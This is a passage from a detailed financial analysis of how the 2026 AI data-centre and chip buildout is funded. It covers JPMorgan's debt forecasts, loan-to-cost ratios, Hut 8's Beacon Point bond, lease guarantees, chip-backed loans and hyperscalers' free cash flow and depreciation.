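Estrada's article seems to contradict the $1.35 trillion in this line. After reporting the bond forecasts for 2026, she writes that data-centre and chip companies outside the core high-grade market would raise about $170 billion more, "though alternative channels will remain relatively small." But $1.35 trillion is about a quarter of all the money in the June plan. It averages $270 billion a year, more than the $250 billion of hyperscaler bonds that the research department expected in 2026.

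The remark may apply only to 2026, in which case private lending has to grow quickly afterwards. If it supplied $100 billion in 2026, it would have to average more than $310 billion in each of the next four years. Or the "alternative channels" may be leveraged finance and securitised products, which are small beside $2.1 trillion of high-grade bonds. Either explanation is more plausible than JPMorgan's research department thinking a quarter of the funding was unimportant, so the remark isn't good evidence that the boom can do without private credit.

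### Why higher loan-to-cost ratios raised the estimate

Estrada reports that the loan-to-cost ratios behind JPMorgan's larger debt forecast averaged above 85%, with some above 90%. If developers now borrow 85% of a project's cost instead of 80%, they take on an extra $5 billion of debt for every $100 billion of construction.

One of the highest ratios came in June 2026, on a data centre in Texas called Beacon Point. Its owner, Hut 8, sold $4.25 billion of bonds at a loan-to-cost ratio of 95%. J.P. Morgan, which led the sale, calls this a record for a bond on this kind of data centre. The ratio implies that the project cost about $4.5 billion and that Hut 8 supplied about $220 million of it. At 85%, Hut 8 would have had to supply about $670 million. Lenders accepted the smaller contribution because a highly rated tenant had already leased the whole site for 15 years.

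High ratios can also let companies build more. With $150 million of its own money, a developer can build a $1 billion data centre at a ratio of 85%, or a $1.5 billion data centre at 90%. This may be why 东方财富网, in a brief report on the June note, connects the 85% average with the $5.5 trillion of spending as well as with the debt. The effect matters most for small developers, who are short of equity, whereas Amazon or Alphabet could pay for many more buildings without a loan.

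Applying an 85% ratio to the whole $5.5 trillion would give almost $4.7 trillion of debt. JPMorgan forecasts $4.1 trillion, or 75%, because the 85% ratio describes loans to individual projects. Hyperscalers also pay for data centres and chips with their own cash, and lenders who buy their ordinary corporate bonds don't measure the debt against the cost of a building.

The building and power infrastructure of Van Nieuwerburgh's $8.2 billion campus cost $2.6 billion. An owner who borrows 85% of that and pays cash for the computing equipment owes $2.2 billion, only 27% of the cost of the whole campus. To reach JPMorgan's overall borrowed share of 75%, the owner would also have to borrow about $3.9 billion for the equipment, or 70% of its price.

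JPMorgan's forecast therefore depends on heavy borrowing for chips, whether through loans secured on the chips or general corporate bonds. Hamid expected borrowing for data centres to level off around 2028 and borrowing for chips to keep growing into 2030, according to *The AI trade could shift back in Nvidia's favor. Here's why*. In August the bank's credit strategists thought loans secured on AI chips could become a market worth trillions of dollars. (金融界 dates this to the end of the century, almost certainly a mistranslation of "decade".) Because chips age quickly, a lender who accepts them as collateral should want either faster repayment or a larger contribution from the owner.

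### A $15 million investment and a $25 million gain

Estrada gives an example of the "perceived value creation" that JPMorgan saw behind the high ratios. A company invests $15 million in a megawatt of capacity, and the stock market adds $25 million to the company's value. If the company borrows 85% of the cost, the loan is $12.75 million and the owners put in $2.25 million.

The loan looks large compared with the cost, but it is only 51% of the market's $25 million valuation. A lender who trusts that valuation sees a cushion of $12.25 million, but $10 million of that reflects investors' optimism and only $2.25 million is money that someone has spent.

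This is a cautious reading of the example. Market capitalisation is the value of a company's shares, which is what is left for shareholders after lenders are repaid. So taken literally, the example means investors value the new megawatt at close to $40 million, including the loan.

If the site's value drops from $25 million to its $15 million cost, the loan is still covered. The lender is exposed once the value falls below the $12.75 million loan, which is 49% below the original market value but only 15% below cost. If the borrower defaults and the site sells for $11 million, the lender loses $1.75 million, or 14% of the loan. If the loan were 90% of cost, the loss would be $2.5 million, or 19%, and if it were 75%, the loss would be $250,000, or about 2%.

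A fall in a company's share price doesn't by itself cause a default, because the lender's claim is on the site and its rent, and the loan is safe as long as the tenant pays. But a company with expensive shares can sell some to repay a loan or finish a delayed project, and it loses that option when the price collapses. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that the value of the collateral depends on AI demand, technical change and the creditworthiness of a few tenants. If demand for AI disappointed, the share price, the tenant's finances and the resale value of the site could all decline together.

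### How the debt share changed between forecasts

In November 2025, Hamid's team expected $1.5 trillion from high-grade bonds and $150 billion from leveraged finance, Bloomberg reported. InvestmentNews also lists securitised products, at up to $40 billion a year or at most $200 billion over five years, and the $1.4 trillion gap. These total about $3.25 trillion, or 64% of the $5.1 trillion. The remaining $1.85 trillion would have come from the companies' own cash and any sales of new shares. That fits the strategists' statement at the time that the hyperscalers would be the largest source of funding.

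| JPMorgan estimate | Years | Total | Debt | Equity | Debt share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2026–2030 | $5.1tn | $3.25tn (inferred) | $1.85tn (inferred) | 64% |
| June 2026 | through 2030 | $5.5tn | $4.1tn | $1.4tn | 75% |
| November 2026 | 2027–2031 | $7.0tn | $4.1tn (inferred) | $2.9tn | 59% |

Between November 2025 and June 2026, JPMorgan raised its debt forecast by about $850 billion, more than twice the increase in its spending forecast. At the earlier debt share of 64%, the extra spending would have added only about $250 billion of debt. The other $600 billion was added because JPMorgan expected companies to borrow a larger share of what they spent. Its forecast for high-grade bonds rose by $600 billion and its forecast for leveraged finance more than doubled, while the companies' own cash fell to the third-largest source of funding, behind high-grade bonds and alternative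 capital.

Higher loan-to-cost ratios probably explain only part of the 11-percentage-point rise in debt's share of total spending. If half of the spending went to projects with their own loans, the ratio on those projects would have had to rise by about 22 points in seven months to produce the whole change. More likely, the strategists also expected the hyperscalers to sell more ordinary bonds.

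JPMorgan suspected that the hyperscalers were borrowing partly to keep their cash in case the economy worsened and borrowing became much more expensive, according to 东方财富网. The strategists also thought the companies could go back to using operating cash flow, or sell shares, if interest rates became less attractive. The $4.1 trillion is therefore partly a forecast of what companies would prefer to do, so calling all of it a "need" is misleading.

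The June forecast probably overestimated the share of spending that debt would fund. It includes $1 trillion of internal cash, an average of $200 billion a year. In late 2025 the hyperscalers were already putting about $500 billion a year of their own cash into capital expenditure, and JPMorgan expected their operating cash flow to grow. Some of that $500 billion went to things other than AI, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

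The 2026 spending supports the same conclusion. The hyperscalers' capital expenditure was $800 billion. Even if they had sold all $368 billion of the year's high-grade AI bonds and spent the proceeds immediately, they would have needed more than $430 billion from other sources, probably mostly their own cash.

In November 2026, JPMorgan shifted its forecast back toward equity. It now called for $2.9 trillion of equity over five years, mostly from companies' own cash flow, because the debt markets were approaching their capacity, 东方财富网 reports. Subtracting this from the $7 trillion total leaves $4.1 trillion of debt, the same as in June, so equity would cover the entire $1.5 trillion increase in expected spending. Equity would average $580 billion a year, much closer to what the hyperscalers had been contributing in late 2025.

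The debt total stayed at $4.1 trillion, but the November forecast leaves out everything companies borrowed in 2026. Adding only that year's $368 billion of high-grade bonds brings the total through 2031 to about $4.5 trillion.

JPMorgan's forecast also still seems to leave a gap for private lenders to fill. It expects about $545 billion in 2027 from high-grade bonds, leveraged finance and securitised products combined, and borrowing will plateau after that, according to 中财网's headline. Five years of borrowing at the 2027 rate would raise $2.7 trillion. To reach $4.1 trillion, the builders would have to borrow about $1.4 trillion more from private credit, banks or governments, the same amount as in the forecast a year before.

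## How data centres are borrowed against

The $4.1 trillion in JPMorgan's June forecast covers debts with very different risks. Microsoft can repay its bondholders from all its earnings, whereas a company that owns a single data centre in Texas can repay its lenders only from that building's rent. The table shows who owes the money under each main structure and what lenders can claim if the borrower doesn't pay.

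| Structure | Who owes the money | What lenders can claim | On a hyperscaler's balance sheet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bond | The hyperscaler | A share of the whole company, but no particular asset | Yes, as debt |
| Convertible bond | The company that sells it | Usually no particular asset | Only if a hyperscaler sold it |
| Bank construction loan | A company that owns the project | The site and its future rent | No, only the tenant's lease once it starts |
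| Project bond | A company that owns the project | The site, its rent and cash reserves | No, only the tenant's lease once it starts |
| SPV debt with a hyperscaler's guarantee | The special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a company set up to own the site | The site, its rent and the guarantee | The lease once it starts, but often not the guarantee |
| Securitised rents | An SPV that owns several data centres | The buildings and their pooled rents | No, only the tenants' leases |
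| Loan secured on chips | Usually a subsidiary of a firm that rents out computing | The chips and the customers' contracts | No |

### Borrowing by the whole company

When a hyperscaler pays for a data centre with an ordinary corporate bond, its shareholders bear the first loss if the building stands empty or the chips age early. Bondholders lose only if the whole company runs short of money. J.P. Morgan points out that the company can also move quickly, because the bond isn't tied to one project and the proceeds can go to buildings, power or chips.

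In August, JPMorgan forecast that just over a quarter of the year's high-grade AI bonds would finance particular projects. If the same share applied to the $2.1 trillion of high-grade bonds in its June forecast, about $1.5 trillion of the $4.1 trillion of debt would depend on large companies' general ability to pay. Most of the other $2.6 trillion would depend on leases, customer contracts or chips. This split is rough, partly because smaller companies also sell general corporate bonds, but it suggests that the hyperscalers' own credit ratings apply to less than half of the debt.

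In April 2026, CoreWeave sold two kinds of company-wide debt, $1.75 billion of ordinary unsecured notes and $3.5 billion of convertible notes. Suppose an investor pays $1,000 for a convertible note that can be exchanged for eight shares. If the share price rises to $150, the investor takes $1,200 of stock and the debt disappears. If it falls to $60, the shares are worth only $480, so the investor keeps the note and expects $1,000 in cash. Convertibles therefore become equity when a company does well but remain debt when it is in trouble. CoreWeave's noteholders are also repaid from its chips only after the lenders who have claims on them, so they would lose money earlier if the chips aged quickly.

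### Construction loans, project bonds and private sales

A bank construction loan pays for a building in instalments as work progresses. It usually lasts a few years, until the developer refinances it. The tenant pays no rent before moving in, so delays and cost overruns first use up the developer's money and then threaten the bank's.

JPMorgan's $9.6 billion for the Stargate campus in Abilene consisted of two such loans. The bank was the sole underwriter of both, so it committed to provide the full amount and took the risk that it might not find other lenders to share it. The developer Crusoe built the campus, and Oracle rents it to supply computing to OpenAI. If OpenAI bought less computing than planned, Oracle would still owe the rent. The lenders therefore depend first on Oracle's finances, and on OpenAI's only if Oracle cannot cover the loss.

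A project bond raises long-term money before construction begins, so the developer does not have to refinance when the building opens. Developers often sell these bonds privately. In a private placement, the borrower negotiates with a small group of investors, typically insurers. Large institutions can trade a "144A-for-life" bond, named after a US securities rule, among themselves, but the borrower never registers it for sale to the public. Both terms refer to how a bond is sold and do not indicate its collateral.

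Jackson and Liu note that Bloomberg's main index of US corporate bonds excludes 144A-for-life issues, although a broader index includes them. An investor who measures AI borrowing by the main index will therefore underestimate it.

### Hut 8's Beacon Point bond, step by step

Hut 8 is a cryptocurrency miner that has moved into building data centres. Its Beacon Point bond of June 2026 is an example of how a lease can support a very large loan.

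Hut 8 first found a tenant. In May, a company with a high investment-grade rating agreed to rent the site for 15 years for at least $9.8 billion, or $25.1 billion if it uses all three five-year renewal options, as Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026) reports. The base rent averages about $650 million a year. Nearly all of it is available to pay the lenders, because the lease is "triple-net", meaning the tenant also pays the property taxes, insurance and maintenance.

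Hut 8 then borrowed through a subsidiary that owns the project. According to Hut 8 (2026), the subsidiary sold $4.25 billion of bonds that pay 6.129% interest and mature in 2042. The debt is non-recourse, which means that if the project fails, lenders can take the data centre but cannot pursue the parent company. It is also fully amortising, so regular payments clear the whole loan by the final date, leaving nothing to refinance.

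Investors accepted a yield 1.65 percentage points above Treasuries, which implies a Treasury yield of about 4.5%. This spread adds about $70 million a year in interest on the full loan, and J.P. Morgan calls it the narrowest ever on a data-centre construction bond. J.P. Morgan also calls the 95% loan-to-cost ratio a record, but it seems to have been a tie. Milbank (2026), a law firm that worked on both deals, gives the same ratio for Hut 8's earlier $3.25 billion River Bend bond.

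Hut 8 contributed only about $220 million. The project's total cost was $12.7 million per megawatt of computing capacity, which is enough for a building and its power supply but not for AI chips. The tenant presumably supplies the chips, so it would bear the first loss if they become obsolete early.

If the subsidiary repaid the loan in 15 equal yearly instalments, each would be about $440 million. The average rent is almost 1.5 times that, so it could fall by 32% and still cover the payments. Discounted at the bond's interest rate, the 15 years of rent are worth $6.3 billion today, about $2 billion more than the loan. This margin explains why lenders accepted so little equity, but it exists only if the tenant keeps paying.

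If the tenant stopped paying, lenders would depend on what another company would give for the site. On the same repayment schedule, their protection grows slowly:

| Time | Loan still owed | How far the site's value can fall below cost before lenders lose |
|---|---|---|
| When the site opens | $4.25bn | 5% |
| After five years of rent | $3.2bn | 28% |
| After ten years of rent | $1.9bn | 59% |

If the tenant defaulted when the site opened and the site sold for 30% less than it cost, lenders would lose $1.1 billion, or 26% of their money. The actual cushion may be smaller than 5%, because some of the proceeds pay fees, which add nothing to what a buyer would pay for the site.

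Moody's rated the bond Baa2, at least five steps below the tenant's own rating at the time. The agency evidently did not consider a strong tenant's lease as safe as that tenant's own debt.

### SPVs and the hyperscalers' guarantees

Although Beacon Point's lease lasts long enough to repay its debt, many newer leases are much shorter. Data-centre leases in the United States used to run for 10 to 15 years, but hyperscalers now want terms closer to the life of their computing equipment, according to *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (Moody's, 2026). To reassure the landlord's lenders, the tenant often adds a residual value guarantee, promising to cover part of the loss if it leaves and the building is worth less than an agreed amount.

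Meta did this for a large campus it is developing through a joint venture. It committed to $12.3 billion of rent for four years from 2029, with options to stay for up to 20 years. Its guarantee covers the first 16 years of operation, with a threshold that starts at $28 billion and falls over time. If Meta left when the threshold was $24 billion and the campus was worth $14 billion, it would owe the venture the $10 billion difference.

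The guarantee moves most of the risk of an empty or outdated campus back to Meta, even though the venture owes the debt. The lenders still face some risk because the payment is capped and conditional, and because Meta might be unable to pay it.

US accounting rules can keep much of this off Meta's balance sheet. A company counts rent for a renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's takes to mean a probability above 70%. It counts a payout under the guarantee only if the payout is "probable". If Meta thinks there is a 60% chance that it will renew, neither the later rent nor the guarantee counts, even though Meta will have to either keep paying rent or leave and cover any shortfall. At the end of 2025, Meta judged payments under the guarantee not probable and recorded no liability for them.

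Hyperscalers also support leases that other companies have signed. Brinsa (2026), in *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown*, cites Google's backstop for Anthropic's data-centre leases in Kentucky and argues that such support can also give the backer rights to the computing capacity. If so, Google gets something in return for its risk, though the capacity would be worth least if a slump forced Google to pay.

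Guarantees by the five main hyperscalers rose from $51 billion to $137 billion, according to a September Moody's study reported in All-Weather Media's *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (2026). They remain small compared with the companies' leases, but a fairly modest guarantee can persuade lenders to finance a whole campus.

### Securitised rents

An owner of several finished data centres can transfer them to an SPV, which sells bonds backed by the combined rent. These bonds depend less on any one tenant than bonds backed by a single building do. The SPV usually divides the debt into slices and pays investors in the senior slices first.

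For example, a pool of buildings worth $1 billion might be financed with $600 million of senior bonds, $150 million of junior bonds and $250 million of the owner's equity. If the buildings' value falls by 30%, the owner loses everything and the junior investors lose $50 million, but the senior investors can still recover all their money. Owners of such pools often plan to refinance after about five years, long before the bonds legally mature, so even a pool with healthy tenants can run into trouble if new lenders are scarce then.

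The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, found in its November 2026 financial stability report that high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (funds that lend to smaller firms) and other private lenders hold the riskier slices of data-centre developers' debt (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). These investors would bear losses before the holders of senior debt. Pooling data-centre debt protects them less than pooling debt on shops or offices would, because a few technology companies rent much of the new data-centre space.

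### Loans secured on chips

Moody's estimates that a data centre's key technology remains useful for four to six years, so lenders who accept chips as collateral have relied mainly on contracts in which a customer agrees to rent the computing power until the loan is repaid.

CoreWeave's lenders gradually accepted more risk in 2026. *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) describes three loans, including one for $8.5 billion in March that earned an investment-grade rating of A3. Another, in May, was for $3.1 billion, borrowed against contracts with two large customers whose own ratings were below investment grade. Moody's rated it Ba2, which is junk. For both loans, the customers' contracts lasted as long as the debt.

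The third loan, in August, was for $2.6 billion, with JPMorgan as one of the two lead arrangers. It runs for about five years, but the contracts behind it average three. If CoreWeave repaid the loan evenly, it would still owe about $1 billion when the average contract ended. If the loan had paid for 85% of the equipment, the chips would need to be worth about a third of their original price to cover that debt. Otherwise, CoreWeave would have to find new customers at a high enough rent. After three years, the chips would be at least halfway through the life that Moody's gives them.

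The August loan cost CoreWeave 5.5 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, compared with 4.5 points for the May loan, although Moody's gave both the same rating. Global Data Center Hub attributes the extra point, worth $26 million a year on the full $2.6 billion, to the two-year gap. That is plausible, because the August loan had more varied customers and was slightly shorter, both of which should have lowered the rate. But lenders may have wanted higher yields on all AI debt by August, and CoreWeave did not name the customers, so the comparison can't isolate the gap's effect.

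Chip designers often guarantee the resale value of chips that their customers use as collateral, according to a Federal Reserve report described in *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026). The guarantee protects the lender in ordinary times, but a slump in AI would reduce the designer's sales just as claims on its guarantees rose.

### Leases that have not started

A hyperscaler that rents a data centre doesn't record the lease on its balance sheet until the landlord hands over the building. Before then, the commitment appears only in a note to the accounts, usually at its undiscounted value. At the handover, the hyperscaler records a liability for the future rent, discounted because the payments are spread over many years.

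These commitments have grown quickly. Moody's counted $662 billion in the five main hyperscalers' accounts to the end of 2025. PIMCO, a large bond-fund manager, put the total at $822 billion in May 2026. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) uses the companies' latest filings to put it at about $1.3 trillion by 22 November, almost 60% above PIMCO's figure from about six months earlier. Microsoft's commitments alone rose from $92.7 billion to $329.1 billion in one financial year, according to 9fin's *Off balance sheet on the mind*.

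Some totals for "off-balance-sheet" obligations are larger. The Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion at seven companies, but about two thirds of that was guarantees and contracts to buy things such as chips and cloud capacity. The rating agency KBRA reached a similar total, and its *AI Credit* (2026) recommends analysing these types of commitment separately because they differ in timing and in how easily a company can cancel them.

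Leung (2026), in *No, Big Tech Isn't Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt*, objects to calling any of this hidden debt, because the companies disclose the commitments in their filings. Leung counted only about $430 billion of actual borrowing at the five hyperscalers in July. Leung is right about the accounting, and the undiscounted totals also exaggerate the burden. If the $1.3 trillion fell due evenly over 15 years, starting about three years from now, it would be worth roughly $780 billion today at 5% interest.

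But a landlord can borrow against a lease before it starts. Hut 8's subsidiary borrowed $4.25 billion against a lease worth $9.8 billion before the site was built. If landlords borrowed in the same proportion against all $1.3 trillion of leases, they would raise about $570 billion. JPMorgan's $4.1 trillion therefore probably includes some landlord borrowing against these leases. Adding the leases to the $4.1 trillion would count many buildings twice, once through the landlord's loan and again through the rent that repays it.

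### How safe a strong tenant makes the debt

These loans are safest when the lease outlasts the debt and the tenant cannot easily leave. Beacon Point meets the first condition. The tenant's chips will probably wear out two or three times during the 15-year lease, but the tenant will owe rent whether or not it replaces them. Hut 8's announcement doesn't describe any cancellation rights for the tenant. Such rights matter most during construction, when landlords commonly have to meet delivery deadlines. A delay would be expensive even if the tenant stayed. Interest on the full loan is about $260 million a year, so ten months of interest would roughly equal Hut 8's contribution to the project.

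Shorter leases leave lenders relying on a renewal or a guarantee. Meta could leave its campus after four years, and its decision will depend partly on whether it wants to fill the campus with a new generation of chips. The guarantee makes leaving expensive if the campus has lost value, so while it applies, it protects lenders almost as well as a long lease would. A short lease without a guarantee would be much riskier, because other tenants might not want such a large and specialised building.

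Refinancing is a smaller danger for project bonds than for bank loans and securitised rents. The yield on ten-year Treasuries rose from 4.19% at the start of January 2026 to 5.29% at the end of September, according to *The Rate Hike Lands Where the Lease and the Loan Disagree* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). If Beacon Point had borrowed at the September yield with the same spread, its yearly payments would have been about $465 million instead of $440 million, and the rent would still have covered them 1.4 times. But a developer whose construction loan falls due when lenders have stopped making new loans could default even if the tenant is paying in full.

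Tenants' finances can also weaken. Oracle's credit rating fell in July 2026, although it had committed to fewer leases than Microsoft or Meta (Bawa, *Microsoft's OpenAI exposure matches Oracle's. Only Oracle got downgraded*, 2026). S&P Global Ratings, in *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), forecasts that the six largest hyperscalers will spend more cash than their businesses bring in in both 2026 and 2027. Most of them are still among the world's strongest companies, and a default by Microsoft or Alphabet looks very unlikely. But a 15-year lease exposes lenders to the tenant's finances in 2040, which today's rating can't reliably predict.

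On this evidence, long leases to the strongest hyperscalers make loans on buildings fairly safe, even with very little equity. The claim is much weaker for loans on chips whose customers can leave before the loan ends, and for leases to tenants that are themselves borrowing heavily. Lenders will find out whether the chip loans are safe first, because the contracts behind CoreWeave's August loan start to run out around 2029. Meta can't leave its campus until its first lease ends in 2033, three years after JPMorgan's June forecast ends.

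## What "profitable for now" means

Much of the debt described so far depends on a few large companies paying their rent and bonds, so it matters whether they make money from what they build. A company can be profitable in four senses. It can report a profit, bring in cash from its business, have cash left over after investing, or earn a good return on its new investments. By late 2026 the hyperscalers were easily profitable in the first two senses, but as a group they had started to fall short on the third. The evidence on returns was encouraging, but much of it came from cloud computing, where a few AI companies had placed some of the largest orders.

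### Alphabet's third quarter, measured four ways

Alphabet's results for July to September 2026 show how far apart these measures can be. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that capital expenditure was 121% of operating cash flow, which implies operating cash flow of about $42 billion.

| Measure | Alphabet, third quarter of 2026 | What it leaves out |
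|---|---|---|
| Accounting profit (net income) | $26.2bn | Most of the quarter's capex, which counts as a cost later |
| Operating cash flow | about $42bn | All capex |
| Free cash flow | –$9.1bn | What the new data centres will earn |
| Return on new investment | Not reported | |

Alphabet's net income would have been $6.7 billion higher without a loss on its shareholdings in other companies, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Cloud Revenue More Than Doubles as Net Income Falls* (2026). Free cash flow was unusually low because Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine and built up an inventory of AI chips to sell to customers. Without the fine, free cash flow would have been about minus $3.9 billion.

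No hyperscaler reports the return on its AI investment, so outsiders have to estimate it. They can compare the extra profit with the extra spending, but a data centre due to open in 2028 has not earned anything yet.

### JPMorgan's case for the hyperscalers

As Estrada describes it, the research department's argument had four premises: the hyperscalers already earn large profits, their operating cash flow will pass $900 billion by 2027, they borrow by choice while terms are good, and they can pay the debt down later.

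The claim about profits is right. In the third quarter Amazon reported a record operating margin of 13.9%, and operating profit at its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, rose 55% to $17.8 billion. Meta's operating profit fell 37%, mainly because of $9.9 billion in legal costs. Without them it would have risen about 11%, according to 第一财经's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026).

The cash-flow forecast also looks reasonable. In June, J.P. Morgan Asset Management estimated that $697 billion of capex would take up 93% of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow in 2026, which puts that cash flow at about $750 billion. Cash flow would need to grow by 20% to reach $900 billion in 2027. Epoch AI, a research institute, calculated from company filings that the hyperscalers' cash flow had been growing by about 23% a year since early 2023. Amazon's rose by 29% in the year to September, to $168.3 billion.

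But spending was growing much faster. Epoch AI estimated that capex was growing about 70% a year, and JPMorgan's forecasts for 2026 and 2027 imply almost the same rate. Capex of $1.1 trillion exceeds operating cash flow of $900 billion by $200 billion, before any dividends or share buybacks. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Weekly Market Recap* (2026) reported in June that the companies had already cut buybacks by 64% in a year.

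### The gap opened early

JPMorgan's June figures implied that the hyperscalers would still have a small surplus in 2026. But in the third quarter, Amazon's free cash flow was about minus $33.5 billion, Alphabet's minus $9.1 billion and Meta's minus $2.1 billion. Microsoft's was plus $18.6 billion, so the four together spent about $26 billion more than their businesses brought in.

Epoch AI had projected that free cash flow for the five main hyperscalers would reach zero around this time, but it expected Alphabet to go negative only in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of 2027. Both went negative sooner. A single quarter can be misleading, because of costs like Alphabet's fine and because Amazon collects much of its cash at the end of the year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the four companies' free cash flow over twelve months was still positive, at $62 billion,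 but 70% lower than a year earlier.

The fourth quarter could be worse than the third. Alphabet kept its 2026 spending plan at $195 billion to $205 billion, which implies $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter, up from $51.4 billion in the third. Microsoft's surplus was partly luck, because suppliers delivered some capacity late and the company spent about $5 billion less than planned.

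Another JPMorgan team seems to contradict this picture. *JPMorgan Raises Tech Buyback Forecast to $900 Billion on Strong Cash Flows* reports that strategists led by Nikolaos Panigirtzoglou expected the technology sector's cash flow to exceed its capex through 2030. Their forecast probably differs because it includes chipmakers. When Amazon buys $10 billion of chips, its free cash flow falls by $10 billion, and much of that money becomes cash flow at Nvidia. The sector can therefore have a surplus while the companies building data centres have a deficit, and Amazon can't use Nvidia's cash to repay its bonds.

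### Whether borrowing is a choice

Lenders usually compare a company's net debt (debt minus cash) with its EBITDA, which is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. According to J.P. Morgan Asset Management, the ratio was 0.9 for the hyperscalers and 2.6 for the average investment-grade company. In September Cembalest put Meta's debt at 0.45 times EBITDA, even after adding the debts of its special-purpose vehicles. Oracle is the exception, with a ratio far above that of a typical large company.

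These ratios support JPMorgan's view that most of the hyperscalers could easily borrow much more. They make the companies' finances look somewhat stronger than they are, because EBITDA excludes the cost of chips wearing out, which is large for a cloud company.

Alphabet's fundraising is consistent with borrowing by choice. It sold $28.7 billion of bonds and other notes and $12.4 billion of shares in a quarter when its free cash flow was only $9.1 billion short. Some of that $41 billion probably repaid older debt or paid for other investments, but Alphabet seems to have raised money well before it needed it.

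The hyperscalers have less choice than they did in 2025, however, when they could have paid for all their data centres from operating cash flow. Capex now exceeds operating cash flow, so they need savings or outside money unless they build less, which is hard to do quickly. At the end of September Alphabet had committed to buy $924 billion of equipment, energy and other supplies in future years, and had another $152 billion of leases that had not started and other obligations. At the third quarter's rate, $924 billion is more than five years of operating cash flow. Part of that sum will pay for chips that Alphabet resells, so customers will cover some of the cost.

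### What paying the debt down would take

A company needs positive free cash flow to repay debt from its own business. Whether the hyperscalers' free cash flow turns positive depends on how fast their operating cash flow and capex grow after 2027. The table applies illustrative growth rates to JPMorgan's 2027 figures. Like the $200 billion gap, it excludes dividends and buybacks.

| Yearly growth in operating cash flow | Yearly growth in capex | First year cash flow covers capex | Total for 2027–2030 |
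|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | None | 2028 | $640bn surplus |
| 23% | 10% | 2029 | $60bn shortfall |
| 10% | None | 2030 | $220bn shortfall |
| 15% | 10% | 2032 | $610bn shortfall |

If capex levels off in 2028, as JPMorgan's credit strategists expected, and cash flow keeps growing at its recent rate, the companies could make up the 2027 shortfall by the end of 2029. 第一财经 reports that S&P Global Ratings also expected the companies' free cash flow to recover by about 2029.

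The first row may be too hopeful, because cash flow has been growing partly because of the new data centres. If the companies stop increasing capex, that growth should slow a year or two later. They also can't cut capex very far, since around the end of the decade they will have to replace the chips they bought in 2025 and 2026.

In August, Gupta and Roberts of the Private Bank argued that AI was starting to pay for itself. They expected customers to pay higher prices as old contracts expired, so that cash from AI could fund more of the investment and the companies would need less new debt and equity. Contrary to their expectations, free cash flow still fell in the third quarter, even though cloud revenue grew faster than in the second.

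The companies can easily afford the interest. At 5%, $200 billion of new debt costs $10 billion a year, or about 1% of the operating cash flow JPMorgan expected for 2027. A few years of deficits wouldn't endanger Microsoft or Alphabet. The argument is weakest for Oracle, which had large debts before the boom.

### How depreciation delays the cost

Depreciation, the gradual deduction of capex from profit, depends on how long a company expects its equipment to last. The same $60 billion purchase of chips reduces annual profit by $10 billion if the company expects to use them for six years, and by $20 billion if it expects to use them for three.

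The delay matters most while spending is growing. Suppose the company buys $60 billion of chips in the first year, increases its purchases by about 70% in each of the next two years, and then holds them steady.

| Year | Cash spent on chips | Deducted from profit, six-year life | Deducted from profit, three-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60bn | $10bn | $20bn |
| 2 | $100bn | $27bn | $53bn |
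| 3 | $170bn | $55bn | $110bn |
| 4 | $170bn | $83bn | $147bn |

By the end of the third year, a company using a six-year life has spent $330 billion and deducted only $92 billion. In the fourth year its spending stops growing, but the yearly deduction rises by another $28 billion and keeps rising until it reaches $170 billion. The rising deduction can therefore hold down the hyperscalers' profits well after their capex has levelled off.

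The companies now assume their equipment will last longer. According to *Smothering Heights* (Cembalest, 2026), Google, Microsoft and Meta wrote off this equipment over three years in 2020. By 2025, Google and Microsoft used six years and Meta used five and a half. Amazon went from four years to six, then down to five.

Cembalest tested what would happen if all five hyperscalers went back to depreciating chips and networking equipment over three years, starting with purchases made in 2023. Their combined yearly depreciation would rise by about $33 billion. Earnings per share would fall by 6% or 7% at four of the companies and by 17% at Oracle. The drop is modest except at Oracle, but the test covers spending only up to 2025, and the hyperscalers roughly doubled their capex in 2026. Alphabet said about 65% of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure, or roughly $33 billion,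 went on servers and networking equipment with six-year lives. Depreciating that one quarter's purchases over three years instead would add more than $5 billion a year to Alphabet's costs.

The best argument that chips have a long useful life is that old ones still earn money. Cembalest notes that Nvidia's A100, from 2020, was still in heavy use and renting at a profit. But most of the rental prices he collected for A100 and H100 chips fell by 20% to 25% in the year to December 2025. If rent falls by 25% every year, a chip earns about 70% of its six-year income in the first three years, while the accounts recognise only half of its cost in that time. Profits then look too high early on and too low later. The shortage of computing power in 2026 may have stopped the fall in rents, if Gupta and Roberts are right that old contracts were renewing at higher prices.

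Changing the assumed life would not alter the $900 billion of operating cash flow, apart from any effect on taxes, because depreciation isn't a cash payment. It would affect share prices, which depend on reported earnings, and any estimate of the return on a data centre.

### What the new data centres earn

Cloud revenue is the clearest sign that customers want the computing power. Its growth sped up at each of the three largest providers during 2026.

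| Cloud business | Growth, second quarter | Growth, third quarter | Third-quarter revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 37% | 39% | $46.0bn |
| Microsoft Azure | 43% | 48% | $33.2bn |
| Google Cloud | 82% | 103% | $30.7bn |

Together they took in $110 billion in the third quarter, 56% more than a year earlier. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said demand still exceeded supply. Google Cloud's growth is a little less impressive than it looks, because part of it came from selling AI chips outright, which brings in a single payment instead of monthly rent.

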